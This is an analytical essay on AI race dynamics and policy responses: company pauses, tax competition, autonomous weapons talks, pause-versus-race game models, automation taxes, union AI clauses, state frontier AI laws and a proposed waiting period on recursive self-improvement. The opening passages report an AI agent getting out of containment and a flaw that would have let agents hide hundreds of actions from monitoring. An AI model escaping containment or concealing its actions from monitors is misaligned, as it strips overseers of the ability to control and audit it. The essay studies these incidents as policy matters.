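CA23 estimates that the leading company is less than a month ahead, so if it stopped for a few weeks it could lose first place. But such a short lead also weakens Plan C, which relies on careful companies having a lead they can use to work on alignment. If Anthropic raced until its AI was nearly too dangerous to control, it would then have only weeks to make it safe. OpenAI's two pauses lasted about two weeks each, and neither visibly drove customers away. By September, OpenAI could not meet demand for Astra. But the pauses may still hurt OpenAI later, since Altman expected the first one to affect more distant releases.

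They also disagree about whether a pause would convince anyone else to slow down. Lifland and his colleagues want AI research to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. Like Irving's proposal, theirs would allow the pause to end. If China still seemed determined to race after the United States had tried hard to negotiate, they would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

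A pause is a weak signal if outsiders cannot tell why the company stopped. 刘 reports that some people suspected "safety" might become a convenient excuse for a training run that had gone badly. 张 describes a similar suspicion among investors after the September calls for restraint, because slowing down for safety sounds better than running short of money. Outside inspectors could help. Reuters reports that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its main safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

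The events of September are not a fair test of Irving's proposal, because a rival had no reason to think its choice would affect how long OpenAI's pause lasted. OpenAI said it would resume training once it had fixed the gap and tested its defences, and did not make this depend on whether others stopped.

Even a pause that nobody copies may be worthwhile if the company uses the time well. OpenAI's record is mixed: an agent got out again less than seven weeks after the first pause should have ended, but the second pause uncovered flaws that the first had not. While training was stopped, the company published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that by November, a central system could cut off a model's output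 within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

A company can find and fix problems like gaps in network security in two weeks. Aligning superintelligent AI may take far longer, and Lifland doubts that even another year or two would be enough to do it with high confidence. He thinks it requires many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China would allow. Alexander would save the slowdown for later, when careful companies could study AI that was close to being dangerous. They might learn more in a month then than they would now, but they could take that month only if they were still ahead.

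## Competition between states

If a government limits AI and its rivals don't, firms may move abroad and take jobs and tax revenue with them, or a rival may gain a military advantage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that states have no central authority above them and cannot count on anyone else for protection, so each tries to preserve its power relative to the others.

Older evidence can show how strong this pressure is, because governments were competing for companies long before AI.

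### Falling corporate tax rates

Suppose two countries each tax company profits at 30 percent and each have $100 billion of profits to tax, so each collects $30 billion. Companies move $5 billion of profits to the country with the lower rate for every percentage point of difference. If country A cuts its rate to 25 percent, it collects 25 percent of $125 billion, or $31.25 billion, while country B collects only $22.5 billion. B would collect more by matching the cut, but each country would then collect $25 billion, less than before either cut its rate.

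With these numbers, a government collects the most by setting its rate at 10 percent plus half its rival's rate, so both would keep cutting until they reached 20 percent. If companies moved only $2.5 billion for each point, the two countries would settle at 40 percent. Rates therefore fall further when companies can move profits more easily.

In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the average corporate tax rate fell from nearly 50 percent in the early 1980s to under 35 percent by 2001. In *Do Countries Compete over Corporate Tax Rates?* (2008), the economists Michael Devereux, Ben Lockwood and Michela Redoano used data from 21 countries to estimate how much of this fall was due to competition. When the average rate elsewhere fell by one point, a country tended to cut its own by about 0.7 points. If every country cut its rate by 3 points for reasons of its own, reactions of that size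 would eventually turn the cut into 10 points. In an earlier version of the paper, they attributed almost all of the fall to stronger competition after governments lifted controls on moving capital abroad.

However, governments may cut taxes at the same time without reacting to one another. In *Tax Competition Among U.S. States* (2017), Robert Chirinko and Daniel Wilson studied capital taxes in American states from 1965 to 2006. Once they accounted for delayed responses and events that affected every state, they found that a state tended to move its taxes in the opposite direction from its rivals. They concluded that the states had mostly cut taxes in response to the same events. Lower rates also did not cause revenue to collapse, partly because governments removed tax breaks as they cut rates.

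### When strict rules spread

Competition can also make rules stricter. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect in *Trading Up* (1995). Federal law let California set tighter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, and other states could then adopt California's limits. Carmakers wanted to sell in California, so they learned to meet its standards. German carmakers that already met American standards later supported stricter ones in Europe, where some of their competitors were less prepared.

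Suppose a company earns $10 billion a year in a large market, and a new safety rule there would cost it $2 billion. It would comply, and moving its headquarters would not help because the rule applies to whatever it sells there. It could still make a less safe version for other countries, but if that saved $500 million a year and maintaining two versions cost $1 billion, it would sell the safer version everywhere. It would then have a reason to want other countries to adopt the rule, since its competitors there would have to pay for safety too.

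The main difference between the two cases is whether a company can avoid the rule by moving. It can shift profits to a country with lower taxes, but it must follow a large market's rules to keep selling to customers there. The legal scholar Anu Bradford adds in *The Brussels Effect* (2020) that such rules spread abroad only if the government can enforce them and companies find it impractical to make a separate version of their product for other markets.

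Some AI rules apply where a system is sold, and others apply where it is developed. The European Union's AI Act covers AI systems sold in the EU wherever the developer is based, so a developer cannot avoid it by moving abroad. But a developer can keep a product out of the EU, as Meta did in 2024 with some of its Llama models, citing unpredictable regulation. A limit on training AI within a country's borders is more like a tax, because a developer can avoid it by training its models elsewhere. This would cause leakage, in which the restricted activity moves to places the limit does not cover. A government with a large market could reduce leakage by barring any model whose training broke the limit. That would not work for weapons, because a rival government buys them for its own use.

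### Loosening AI rules to keep up

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The deadline for uses such as hiring would move from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and the deadline for AI built into products such as machinery from August 2027 to as late as August 2028. The Commission said the technical standards that companies needed to comply were not ready, and it also presented the delay as part of a wider effort to make Europe more competitive. In July 2025, the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause, partly on competitive grounds.

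Late standards would have been a problem even if Europe had no rivals, so the delay is only partial evidence of a race to the bottom. A postponed rule may also still take effect.

In the United States, the House of Representatives voted in May 2025 to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. In December, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. The order's stated reason was that American companies could not win a race against foreign adversaries if they had to follow fifty different sets of rules.

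That argument combines two problems, inconsistent state rules and competition with foreign adversaries. Fifty sets of rules would be a nuisance even without a foreign rival, and a single strict federal law would fix that as well as a lenient one. Only the competition with adversaries is a reason to prefer lenient rules. State laws have also spread despite this pressure, probably because a developer cannot easily give up customers in California or New York.

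In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) observe that the Trump administration and other critics of regulation cite the danger of losing ground to competitors. They doubt that the US government has consistently behaved as if it were in a race, since it allowed Nvidia to sell powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that expected AI to decide which country dominated the world would have strong reasons not to export such chips.

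In November 2026, Trump said that guardrails must not leave the United States far behind China. He also said that the country was ahead, so it could give up some of its lead and still meet this condition. But he did not say how far behind was too far, and officials cannot measure China's progress precisely, so they could reject almost any rule by pointing to what China might be doing in secret.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

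Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without a human decision. A state that insists on human approval may put itself at a direct military disadvantage. An enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its operator, but a drone that chooses its own target can continue without the link. Machines can also react faster than people.

Governments have acknowledged the dangers of AI while continuing to build it. In February 2023, the United States launched a declaration on military AI that called for militaries to use it within a responsible human chain of command. That August, the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years to offset China's larger forces.

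The effort has grown since. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). Two weeks later, he asked for $50 billion to expand production of autonomous and robotic systems (Oliverio, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, 2026). An internal memo then set near-term deadlines for establishing the command (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

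The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* gives competition as a reason for spending more. It cites the threat from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and recommends adding almost $92 billion to the President's discretionary request for areas including drones, munitions and shipbuilding. It also says the military has been slow to learn from recent wars.

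Most governments say they want rules on AI weapons. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a United Nations resolution. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) treats the vote as a sign of broad support for controls on these weapons. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that campaigners told Newsweek 130 countries favour a binding agreement and only about a dozen oppose one.

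The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel think existing humanitarian law is sufficient, and that the United States prefers guidelines to binding rules. The International Committee of the Red Cross thinks existing law does not adequately cover the particular risks of these weapons.

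At a conference in Geneva in November, a clear majority initially supported negotiating a binding agreement on AI weapons by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the two governments weakened the text. Under the draft at about two o'clock on the final morning, states would still "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions", but it no longer had to be binding. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions had been removed.

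Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a group of experts will work on the text in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether to make it binding. The Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference called this a significant step forward after more than ten years of discussion. Løvold, who wants binding rules, thinks supporters will have to pursue them elsewhere.

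This is a weak example of the problem because the main opponents of a ban reject the argument's second premise, that rivals recognize the harm. They say that the law already covers these weapons, not that they would accept a ban if their rivals did. This position may be sincere, or it may suit a government that expects to win an arms race. The Geneva talks could not settle which, because a state could refuse its consent in either case.

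A smaller power that wants a ban may be less able to defend itself if it gives up these weapons and a hostile neighbour does not, even if it was right about the danger. The Straits Times notes that armies have already used semi-autonomous, AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. Each army has some reason for caution, since a weapon that behaves unpredictably could hit its own side. But an army may care much less about accidents that kill civilians in another country.

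### When a state would choose to pause

Superintelligence could be more dangerous to its own builder than any drone. Roussel and colleagues calculate how bad losing control of it would have to be before a state gained by pausing. In their model, two states each choose once whether to race or pause, and each state can face three outcomes:

- It wins the race safely, which is worth 1.
- Its rival wins safely, which is worth 1 − *W*. The number *W* is the winner's advantage, so at *W* = 1 the loser gets nothing.
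- Somebody loses control of the AI, which costs both states *C*. At *C* = 5, this is five times as bad as a safe win is good.

The winner's AI is safe if the winner paused to take every precaution, but there is a 15 percent chance of disaster if it raced. Roussel and colleagues chose this figure based on surveys in which 38 to 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction.

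Suppose *W* is 1 and the two states are equally capable. If they make the same choice, each wins half the time. In one version of the model, a state that races while the other pauses wins 82 percent of the time. At *C* = 1, its average payoff is therefore 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15), or 0.57. The table gives a state's average payoffs, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| | *C* = 1 | *C* = 5 | *C* = 10 |
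|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, its rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.08 | −0.53 |
| It pauses, its rival races | 0.06 | −0.43 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.33 | −1.08 |

At *C* = 1, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. A mutual pause can hold once *C* reaches about 1.6. At *C* = 5, the states are in an assurance game, and a state does better to pause if it thinks its rival is more than 20 percent likely to pause too. Once *C* reaches about 8.9, a state gains by pausing alone, and at *C* = 10, pausing is the best choice whatever the rival does.

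A gap in capability moves these points. The next table shows which values of *C* produce each result, depending on how often the leader would win if both states made the same choice.

| | Leader wins 50% | Leader wins 73% | Leader wins 88% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | below 1.6 | below 2.8 | below 1.4 |
| Leader pauses, follower races | never | never | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Both race or both pause, depending on trust | 1.6 to 8.9 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never |
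| Both pause | above 8.9 | above 4.3 | above 3.6 |

When the states are level, trust matters over a wide range of costs. When one is far ahead, trust matters less because the leader can safely pause whatever its rival does. But the leader's pause may give the follower a reason to race. In the last column, racing while the leader pauses raises the follower's chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. Roussel and colleagues call this case Subversion. Trust would not help, because the follower would race whatever it expected the leader to do. Persuading the follower that *C* is higher could lead it to pause as well.

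Pausing also becomes easier if winning matters less. If *W* fell from 1 to 0.7, level states could pause together once *C* reached about 0.8, and a state would pause alone at about 5.9. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that losing the race is much less frightening if advanced AI does not give the winner a decisive strategic advantage.

Greater uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence has a larger effect, because in the formulas it makes a racer's extra speed matter less to who wins. If the model's measure of uncertainty doubled, level states could pause together at about 0.8, and a state would pause alone at about 2.2.

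The word "pause" may be misleading, because when both states pause in the model, one of them still wins and gets superintelligence with no risk of disaster. This may make pausing look better than it is. A ban that kept things as they are could be worth less than 0.50 to each state, and *C* would then have to be higher before either accepted it. Safety research might also fail to remove all the danger, however long the states waited.

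Roussel and colleagues argue that states perceive increasing harm from AI. They cite expert warnings, opinion polls and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. They also cite President Biden's executive order on AI safety from that year, but Trump revoked it in January 2025 and has since called such fears a hoax. Their evidence is therefore stronger for experts and the public than for the American government. Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, though anyone can check the paper's formulas.

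The researchers also note that the model treats each state as a single rational actor. A president facing an election in two years may care more about being blamed for falling behind China than about a disaster that might come later.

### When only relative power counts

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, reach a much bleaker result, in which each state cuts safety to the lowest level it can manage. They assume that states care more about being ahead of their rivals than about being safe. A state's payoff is its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's capability, where ψ measures how strong the rivalry is. Making AI safer slows the growth of a state's capability, which lowers its payoff.

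Suppose a state reaches a capability of 10 by racing but only 8 by taking precautions.

| | Mild rivalry (ψ = 0.5) | Fierce rivalry (ψ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Both take precautions | 4 | −8 |
| It races, its rival takes precautions | 6 | −6 |
| It takes precautions, its rival races | 3 | −12 |
| Both race | 5 | −10 |

Racing adds 2 to a state's payoff in every case. But the states are in a prisoner's dilemma only when the rivalry is fierce, because only then would both prefer mutual precautions to a mutual race. When the rivalry is mild, each state does better by its own measure if both race than if both take precautions.

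Catalini and colleagues attribute the race to rivalry, but in this formula a state would race even without a rival. Safety slows a state down and adds nothing to its payoff, so even a state indifferent to its rival (ψ = 0) would cut safety to the minimum. This result follows from the assumption that governments ignore the danger. If expected harm from its own AI also reduced a racing state's payoff by 3, taking precautions would become its best choice at either level of rivalry.

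This is the main difference from the model of Roussel and colleagues, in which states fear both losing the race and losing control. If *C* were 0 in their model, two evenly matched states would always race too. Catalini and colleagues say they leave out the danger of losing control because defeat by a rival is immediate, while misaligned AI is a future threat. A government that thought this way might give a disaster only a fifth of its true weight. A *C* of 5 would then count as 1, and two evenly matched states that could have paused together would instead be in a prisoner's dilemma.

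Fear of a rival can also outweigh a danger that a government takes seriously. *Superintelligence Strategy*, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, warns that officials might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative were falling behind, and compares this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". In terms of the first model, such officials would think losing the race was almost as bad as losing control.

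Which model fits better depends partly on what China is doing. Critics of a ban on superintelligence point out that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan to reach it with more than $53 billion of investment. But this was a company's plan, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Chinese government is racing. They find little sign of the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and note that the American technology industry does much of the lobbying that promotes the idea of a race.

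Even a mistaken belief in a race could start one. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the belief that a race is under way takes hold in the United States. Neither side could easily check what the other was doing. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that advanced AI, which companies develop inside commercial computing clouds, is much harder for outsiders to monitor than nuclear weapons. If the American government loosened its rules because it wrongly thought China was racing, China might speed up in response, and the American government might take this as proof that it had been right.

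## Rules that bind every competitor at once

Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build better ones, but its CEO, Dario Amodei, wants a law that would make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the difference to investors, who want AI companies to keep pace with their rivals. A company loses less by waiting if its rivals have to wait too.

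If a law makes both firms in the two-firm table hold back, each gets 3 points instead of 2, and neither has to trust the other. Mill wanted a law on working hours for the same reason.

A law protects a firm only from the rivals it covers, so a firm that complies can still lose business to rivals outside it. Firms may also break the law. If a firm has a 25 percent chance of getting caught, the fine has to be more than four times what the firm gains by breaking the law to deter it.

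The third weakness is capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to suit themselves. Suppose a safety rule costs every developer $50 million a year. That is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but 10 percent for one that earns $500 million. The larger company might support the rule because it hurts smaller rivals, or push for a weak rule to prevent a stricter one.

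### Taxing automation

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose an automation tax, which in the seven-firm example came to 30 percent of a worker's wage for each automated task. Each job in that example is a single task, so automated tasks are easy to count.

Real jobs are harder to divide up. Suppose ten bank clerks start using AI to draft letters, and a year later the bank needs only eight. The tax office would have to decide whether the bank had automated two jobs, a fifth of every job, or nothing because two clerks had retired. It could use a simpler measure, but each has problems:

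| What the government taxes | What the tax office needs | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts in payroll | Records it already has | A firm that is losing customers pays, while a new firm that never hired anyone does not |
| Spending on AI | Bills from AI suppliers | AI that helps workers costs as much in tax as AI that replaces them |
| Layoffs caused by AI | The employer's explanation | The employer can give another reason |

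Employers already seem reluctant to say that AI caused layoffs. In March 2025, New York State began asking employers that filed notice of large layoffs whether automation was a cause. None that filed in the first few months said yes, and a tax would give them another reason to say no. That November, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill to make major companies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor. The bill would produce more figures, but they would still depend on which layoffs employers chose to attribute to AI.

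A tax on AI spending would also need frequent changes. AI costs 0.30 per task in the seven-firm example, so a 100 percent tax would add the required 0.30. If the cost fell to 0.10, the rate would have to rise to 300 percent. Subsidizing the tasks that people still do would be easier to administer, because payroll records show whom a firm employs. But a subsidy of 0.30 would cost the government 0.195 per position in the example, whereas the tax would raise 0.105.

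Firms could avoid the tax by sending work abroad. With the tax, AI costs 0.60 per task at home. If a foreign supplier charges 0.40 to do the same task with AI, the firm will use the supplier, and the home country will lose both the job and the tax. The government could tax the imported service too. Many countries already make businesses account for value-added tax on services they buy from abroad. But that tax depends only on the price, whereas for an automation tax the authorities would have to find out whether a person or an AI system abroad had done the work.

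No national government appears to have taxed automation task by task. The usual example of a "robot tax" comes from South Korea, which in 2017 reduced a tax credit for investment in automation by up to two percentage points. A company that spent $10 million on equipment therefore lost at most $200,000. South Korea still had more robots per factory worker than any other country in 2023, though it might have had more without the change. The European Parliament considered asking companies to report how much robots contributed to their results, so that governments could tax that contribution, but dropped the idea in 2017.

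Many economists think governments should not tax automation. Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed in 1971 that, under certain conditions, a government should tax what people earn and consume without distorting how firms produce things. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, argued similarly against a robot tax in 2017. He asked why governments should single out robots when check-in kiosks and word processors also replace workers. He thought it better to accept the extra output and use taxes and benefits to protect people who lose their jobs.

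Others would accept only a small or temporary tax. In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2022), Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning estimated that the best tax on robots in the United States was between 1 and 3.7 percent of their value. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), by Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles, supports a tax only until workers who cannot easily change occupation have retired.

These papers propose a tax to reduce inequality but leave out the lost sales that justify a much larger tax in the seven-firm example. At the halfway point in that example, using AI for a task saves 0.20 after integration costs, and the tax would stop firms from automating that task. The tax does more good than harm if the layoff would have destroyed 0.35 of spending, but it wastes the 0.20 saving if people would have spent that money elsewhere in the economy.

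### Contracts that cover a whole industry

A union that bargains with most of an industry's employers can set limits that apply to all of them. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) does this for American screenwriters, negotiating with an alliance of the major studios and streaming services. Its 2023 contract has several rules on AI:

- AI output does not count as a writer's work, so a studio cannot have AI write a first draft and then pay a writer only the lower fee for rewriting it.
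- A studio cannot make a writer use AI, and a writer who wants to use it needs the studio's consent.
- A studio must tell a writer if any material it provides came from AI.

Polygon reports that the contract also set a minimum size for writers' rooms, the teams that write television series. The minimum ranges from three to six people, depending on the number of episodes. Studios therefore cannot compete by using AI to shrink those teams below it.

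The writers were on strike for 148 days before they got this contract, and 99 percent of those who voted approved it (Michigan Public, 2023). Actors also went on strike that summer, and an economist at the Milken Institute, a think tank, estimated that the two strikes together cost the economy more than $5 billion.

The next contract took only weeks to negotiate, Fortune (2026) reports. Union members ratified it by 4,282 votes to 456, according to WGA East's *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement with AMPTP* (2026). The contract runs until May 2030 and keeps the 2023 terms except where it changed them, according to the WGA. Screen Daily reports that studios must now notify the union in writing if they license writers' work to train AI. The union can then ask to discuss payment, which is weaker than a right to refuse.

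The AI rules have survived a renegotiation without another strike. Studios may find them acceptable, or the rules may not yet restrict studios much. The contract has not protected the total number of jobs. The WGA's western branch counted 42 percent fewer television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season than in the one before, although the strikes and cuts in studio spending could explain the drop without AI. The contract also does not stop studios from making fewer series, and it does not cover producers who never signed it, including most people who make videos for the internet.

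Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf Coasts won stricter limits on automation. About 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association went on strike for three days in October 2024, which JPMorgan analysts estimated could cost the economy as much as $5 billion a day. Employers first agreed to raise wages by 62 percent over six years, then settled the dispute over automation in January 2025. The contract keeps an earlier ban on fully automated terminals and equipment. Employers can add semi-automated cranes, but press reports say they must hire at least one more worker for each new crane. This hiring requirement reduces what employers save by automating, much as a tax would.

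The contract covers container ports from Maine to Texas until September 2030. An employer cannot move a port abroad, but shippers can send some cargo through the West Coast, where a different union has allowed automated terminals. In June 2024, the union called off contract talks after accusing the shipping company Maersk and its terminal business of breaking the earlier ban with an automatic gate that let trucks through without union workers. The union said it had first found the gate in Mobile, Alabama. Union members can see a new gate or crane at work, but a screenwriter may not be able to tell how a studio produced its notes on a script.

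### What state laws ask of frontier developers

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law regulating frontier AI developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the New York law, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law.

| Law | Takes effect | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
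| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

In California and New York, the main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This spares smaller companies the cost, but a small company could still build a dangerous model.

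None of these laws limits how fast a company can develop AI. The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 came closest, because it would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul and the legislature later agreed on a version without the ban.

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework. A company that promised in its framework to pause could therefore break the law by carrying on. But the rule may lead companies to promise less, and the maximum fine equals only about twenty minutes of OpenAI's revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

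### A waiting period before AI helps build AI

Amodei's November essay goes much further. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, notes that his proposals would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, lists five principles:

1. **Risk assessments.** Companies assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
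2. **Testing.** Government agencies or licensed outside testers examine each frontier model, and the government can block its release, training or internal use.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees.
4. **A speed limit.** Companies wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.
5. **Pacing.** The government limits how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

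The speed limit is for recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build even better ones. Amodei thinks models may soon be able to do this without human intervention or understanding, and that letting them would be dangerous. The wait would initially last 60 to 90 days, and an agency could make it much longer.

A company could continue its research with its previous model while it waited to use a new one. Suppose a new model arrives every 60 days and makes research 20 percent faster than the last one did. With a 60-day wait, researchers are always one model behind, so they work at about 83 percent of the speed the newest model would allow. If new models arrived every 20 days, researchers would be three models behind and work at about 58 percent of that speed. The same wait therefore slows research more as AI progress accelerates.

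The main objection is that the proposed waiting period is too short. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Amodei had argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposal would not provide that much time.

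Even those estimates may be too high if companies can avoid the rule. Lifland says his estimates for a 60-to-90-day wait generously assume that it applies to every small improvement. Amodei's rule covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might release a series of smaller upgrades and argue that none was significant. It could also disguise the purpose of its research. Anthropic lets staff use a new model for safety work during its voluntary wait, but a model that writes better monitoring software may also produce code that speeds up training. An embedded evaluator would have a better chance of noticing this than an agency that read quarterly reports.

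The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel would start the clock only when a company releases the model to the public. His reasoning, as AdamYedidia (2026) summarizes it in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, is that a company that isn't confident enough to release a model certainly shouldn't use it to build the next one. This rule would stop a company from racing ahead with models that nobody outside had seen. But a company that wanted to start the clock would also have a reason to release a model before its protections against misuse were ready.

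Critics also disagree about what the government should limit. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) describes three approaches: limiting inputs such as computing power, requiring companies to meet safety standards before continuing, and limiting the speed of progress itself. Leicht thinks companies could get around input limits fairly easily, and he would combine all three approaches.

In September, Amodei was open to limiting the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. Parekh writes in a second post on the essay that Amodei now prefers to block models that pass a capability threshold without enough improvement in safety and security, because this rewards companies for making models safer. Lifland prefers limits on computing power. He supports letting the government block dangerous models, but thinks the science of risk assessment is too weak to avoid disputes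 over which ones to block. An agency could measure computing power more easily than judge whether a model was safe, but would still have to check what the company used that power for.

A US law would not bind Chinese developers, so Amodei would combine it with tighter controls on chip exports, limits on China's remote access to data centres, and better protection against the theft or copying of American models. According to Parekh, Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. Gould and Bostock estimate a delay of about four months, which would fit within that lead. Lifland's group wants an international agreement, but AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic rules may be good.

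### Companies that help write their own rules

Amodei writes that nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves, because "the defection of one company" could put the public at risk. But Anthropic has also tried to shape the rules that would replace self-regulation. In October, *Politico* published a draft federal law that the company had been circulating among lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and argues that the draft could make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now and block stronger laws later. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company said it would revise the draft after a backlash from safety advocates.

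The November essay is less open to that criticism. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can mostly exceed, and says companies that comply should still be liable for harm caused by their carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Lawmakers will be better able to judge Anthropic's intentions when the company supports or opposes the details of an actual bill.

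Congress may soon consider a rule that binds every AI company, since Democrats take control of both houses in January. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that Democrats will try to regulate AI but that the Trump administration will veto whatever they pass. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so Democrats would need many Republican votes. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks Republicans who have seen the consequences of inaction may cooperate. Companies could still challenge a law in court, for example by arguing that a ban on releasing a model violates their right to free speech.

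### What each kind of rule depends on

| | Automation tax | Industry-wide contract | Law for frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Every firm in the country that automates | Employers that sign | A few companies at or near the frontier |
| What somebody must observe | Which tasks AI does in thousands of firms | Staffing, equipment, and where a script came from | What models can do and how companies use them internally |
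| How fast it acts | After a law passes and the tax office can measure automation | Once members ratify it, sometimes after a strike | After a law passes and an agency can enforce it |

Union contracts need the least new enforcement, because union members already work where violations would occur. But the contracts leave out workers without a strong union and expire after a few years. An automation tax could cover those workers, but it requires the most information and would face the most disputes over what to count. A frontier AI law would require monitoring the fewest companies, although judging one model may take more expertise than checking many payrolls.

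Speed matters most for rules on frontier developers. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act more than eighteen months before it was due to take effect. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026), published in June, warns that AI could become as capable as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the several years that Congress can take to act. Once the waiting period it proposes became law, an agency could lengthen it without another vote, which would allow a faster response. But this would also make the agency the obvious place for companies to lobby for a shorter one.

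## Conditional promises and agreements between companies

Companies can act before a legislature does by each promising to slow down if enough others do too. Economists call this an assurance contract, which binds its signers only once a set number have signed. Crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter work this way, charging backers only if a project reaches its funding target.

### Five developers and a threshold

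Suppose five AI developers compete, and each one that races gains 1 point and lowers the other four's scores by half a point each. Each developer gets 3 points if all five pace themselves, 2 if all five race, and 1 if it alone paces itself. The table shows what one developer gets by signing or refusing a contract to pace, depending on how many signatures the contract needs.

| Other developers that sign | Five needed: sign | Five needed: refuse | Four needed: sign | Four needed: refuse |
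|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Three | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Two or fewer | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If the contract takes effect only when all five developers sign, signing is never worse than refusing. A developer whose rivals have all signed decides whether the deal happens, and gets 3 by signing and 2 by refusing. If any rival refuses, the deal fails and the developer is no worse off for having signed.

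However, a developer that expects the deal to fail also gains nothing by signing, so all five might refuse. In 1998, Alex Tabarrok proposed a solution, the dominant assurance contract, in which, if the deal fails, a sponsor pays a bonus to everyone who signed. With a bonus of 0.1, a developer gets 2.1 by signing a deal that fails and 2 by refusing. Signing is then the best choice whatever the others do, so all five sign and the sponsor pays nothing. In laboratory experiments with crowdfunding, Tabarrok and the economists Timothy Cason and Robertas Zubrickas found that such bonuses helped more projects reach their targets.

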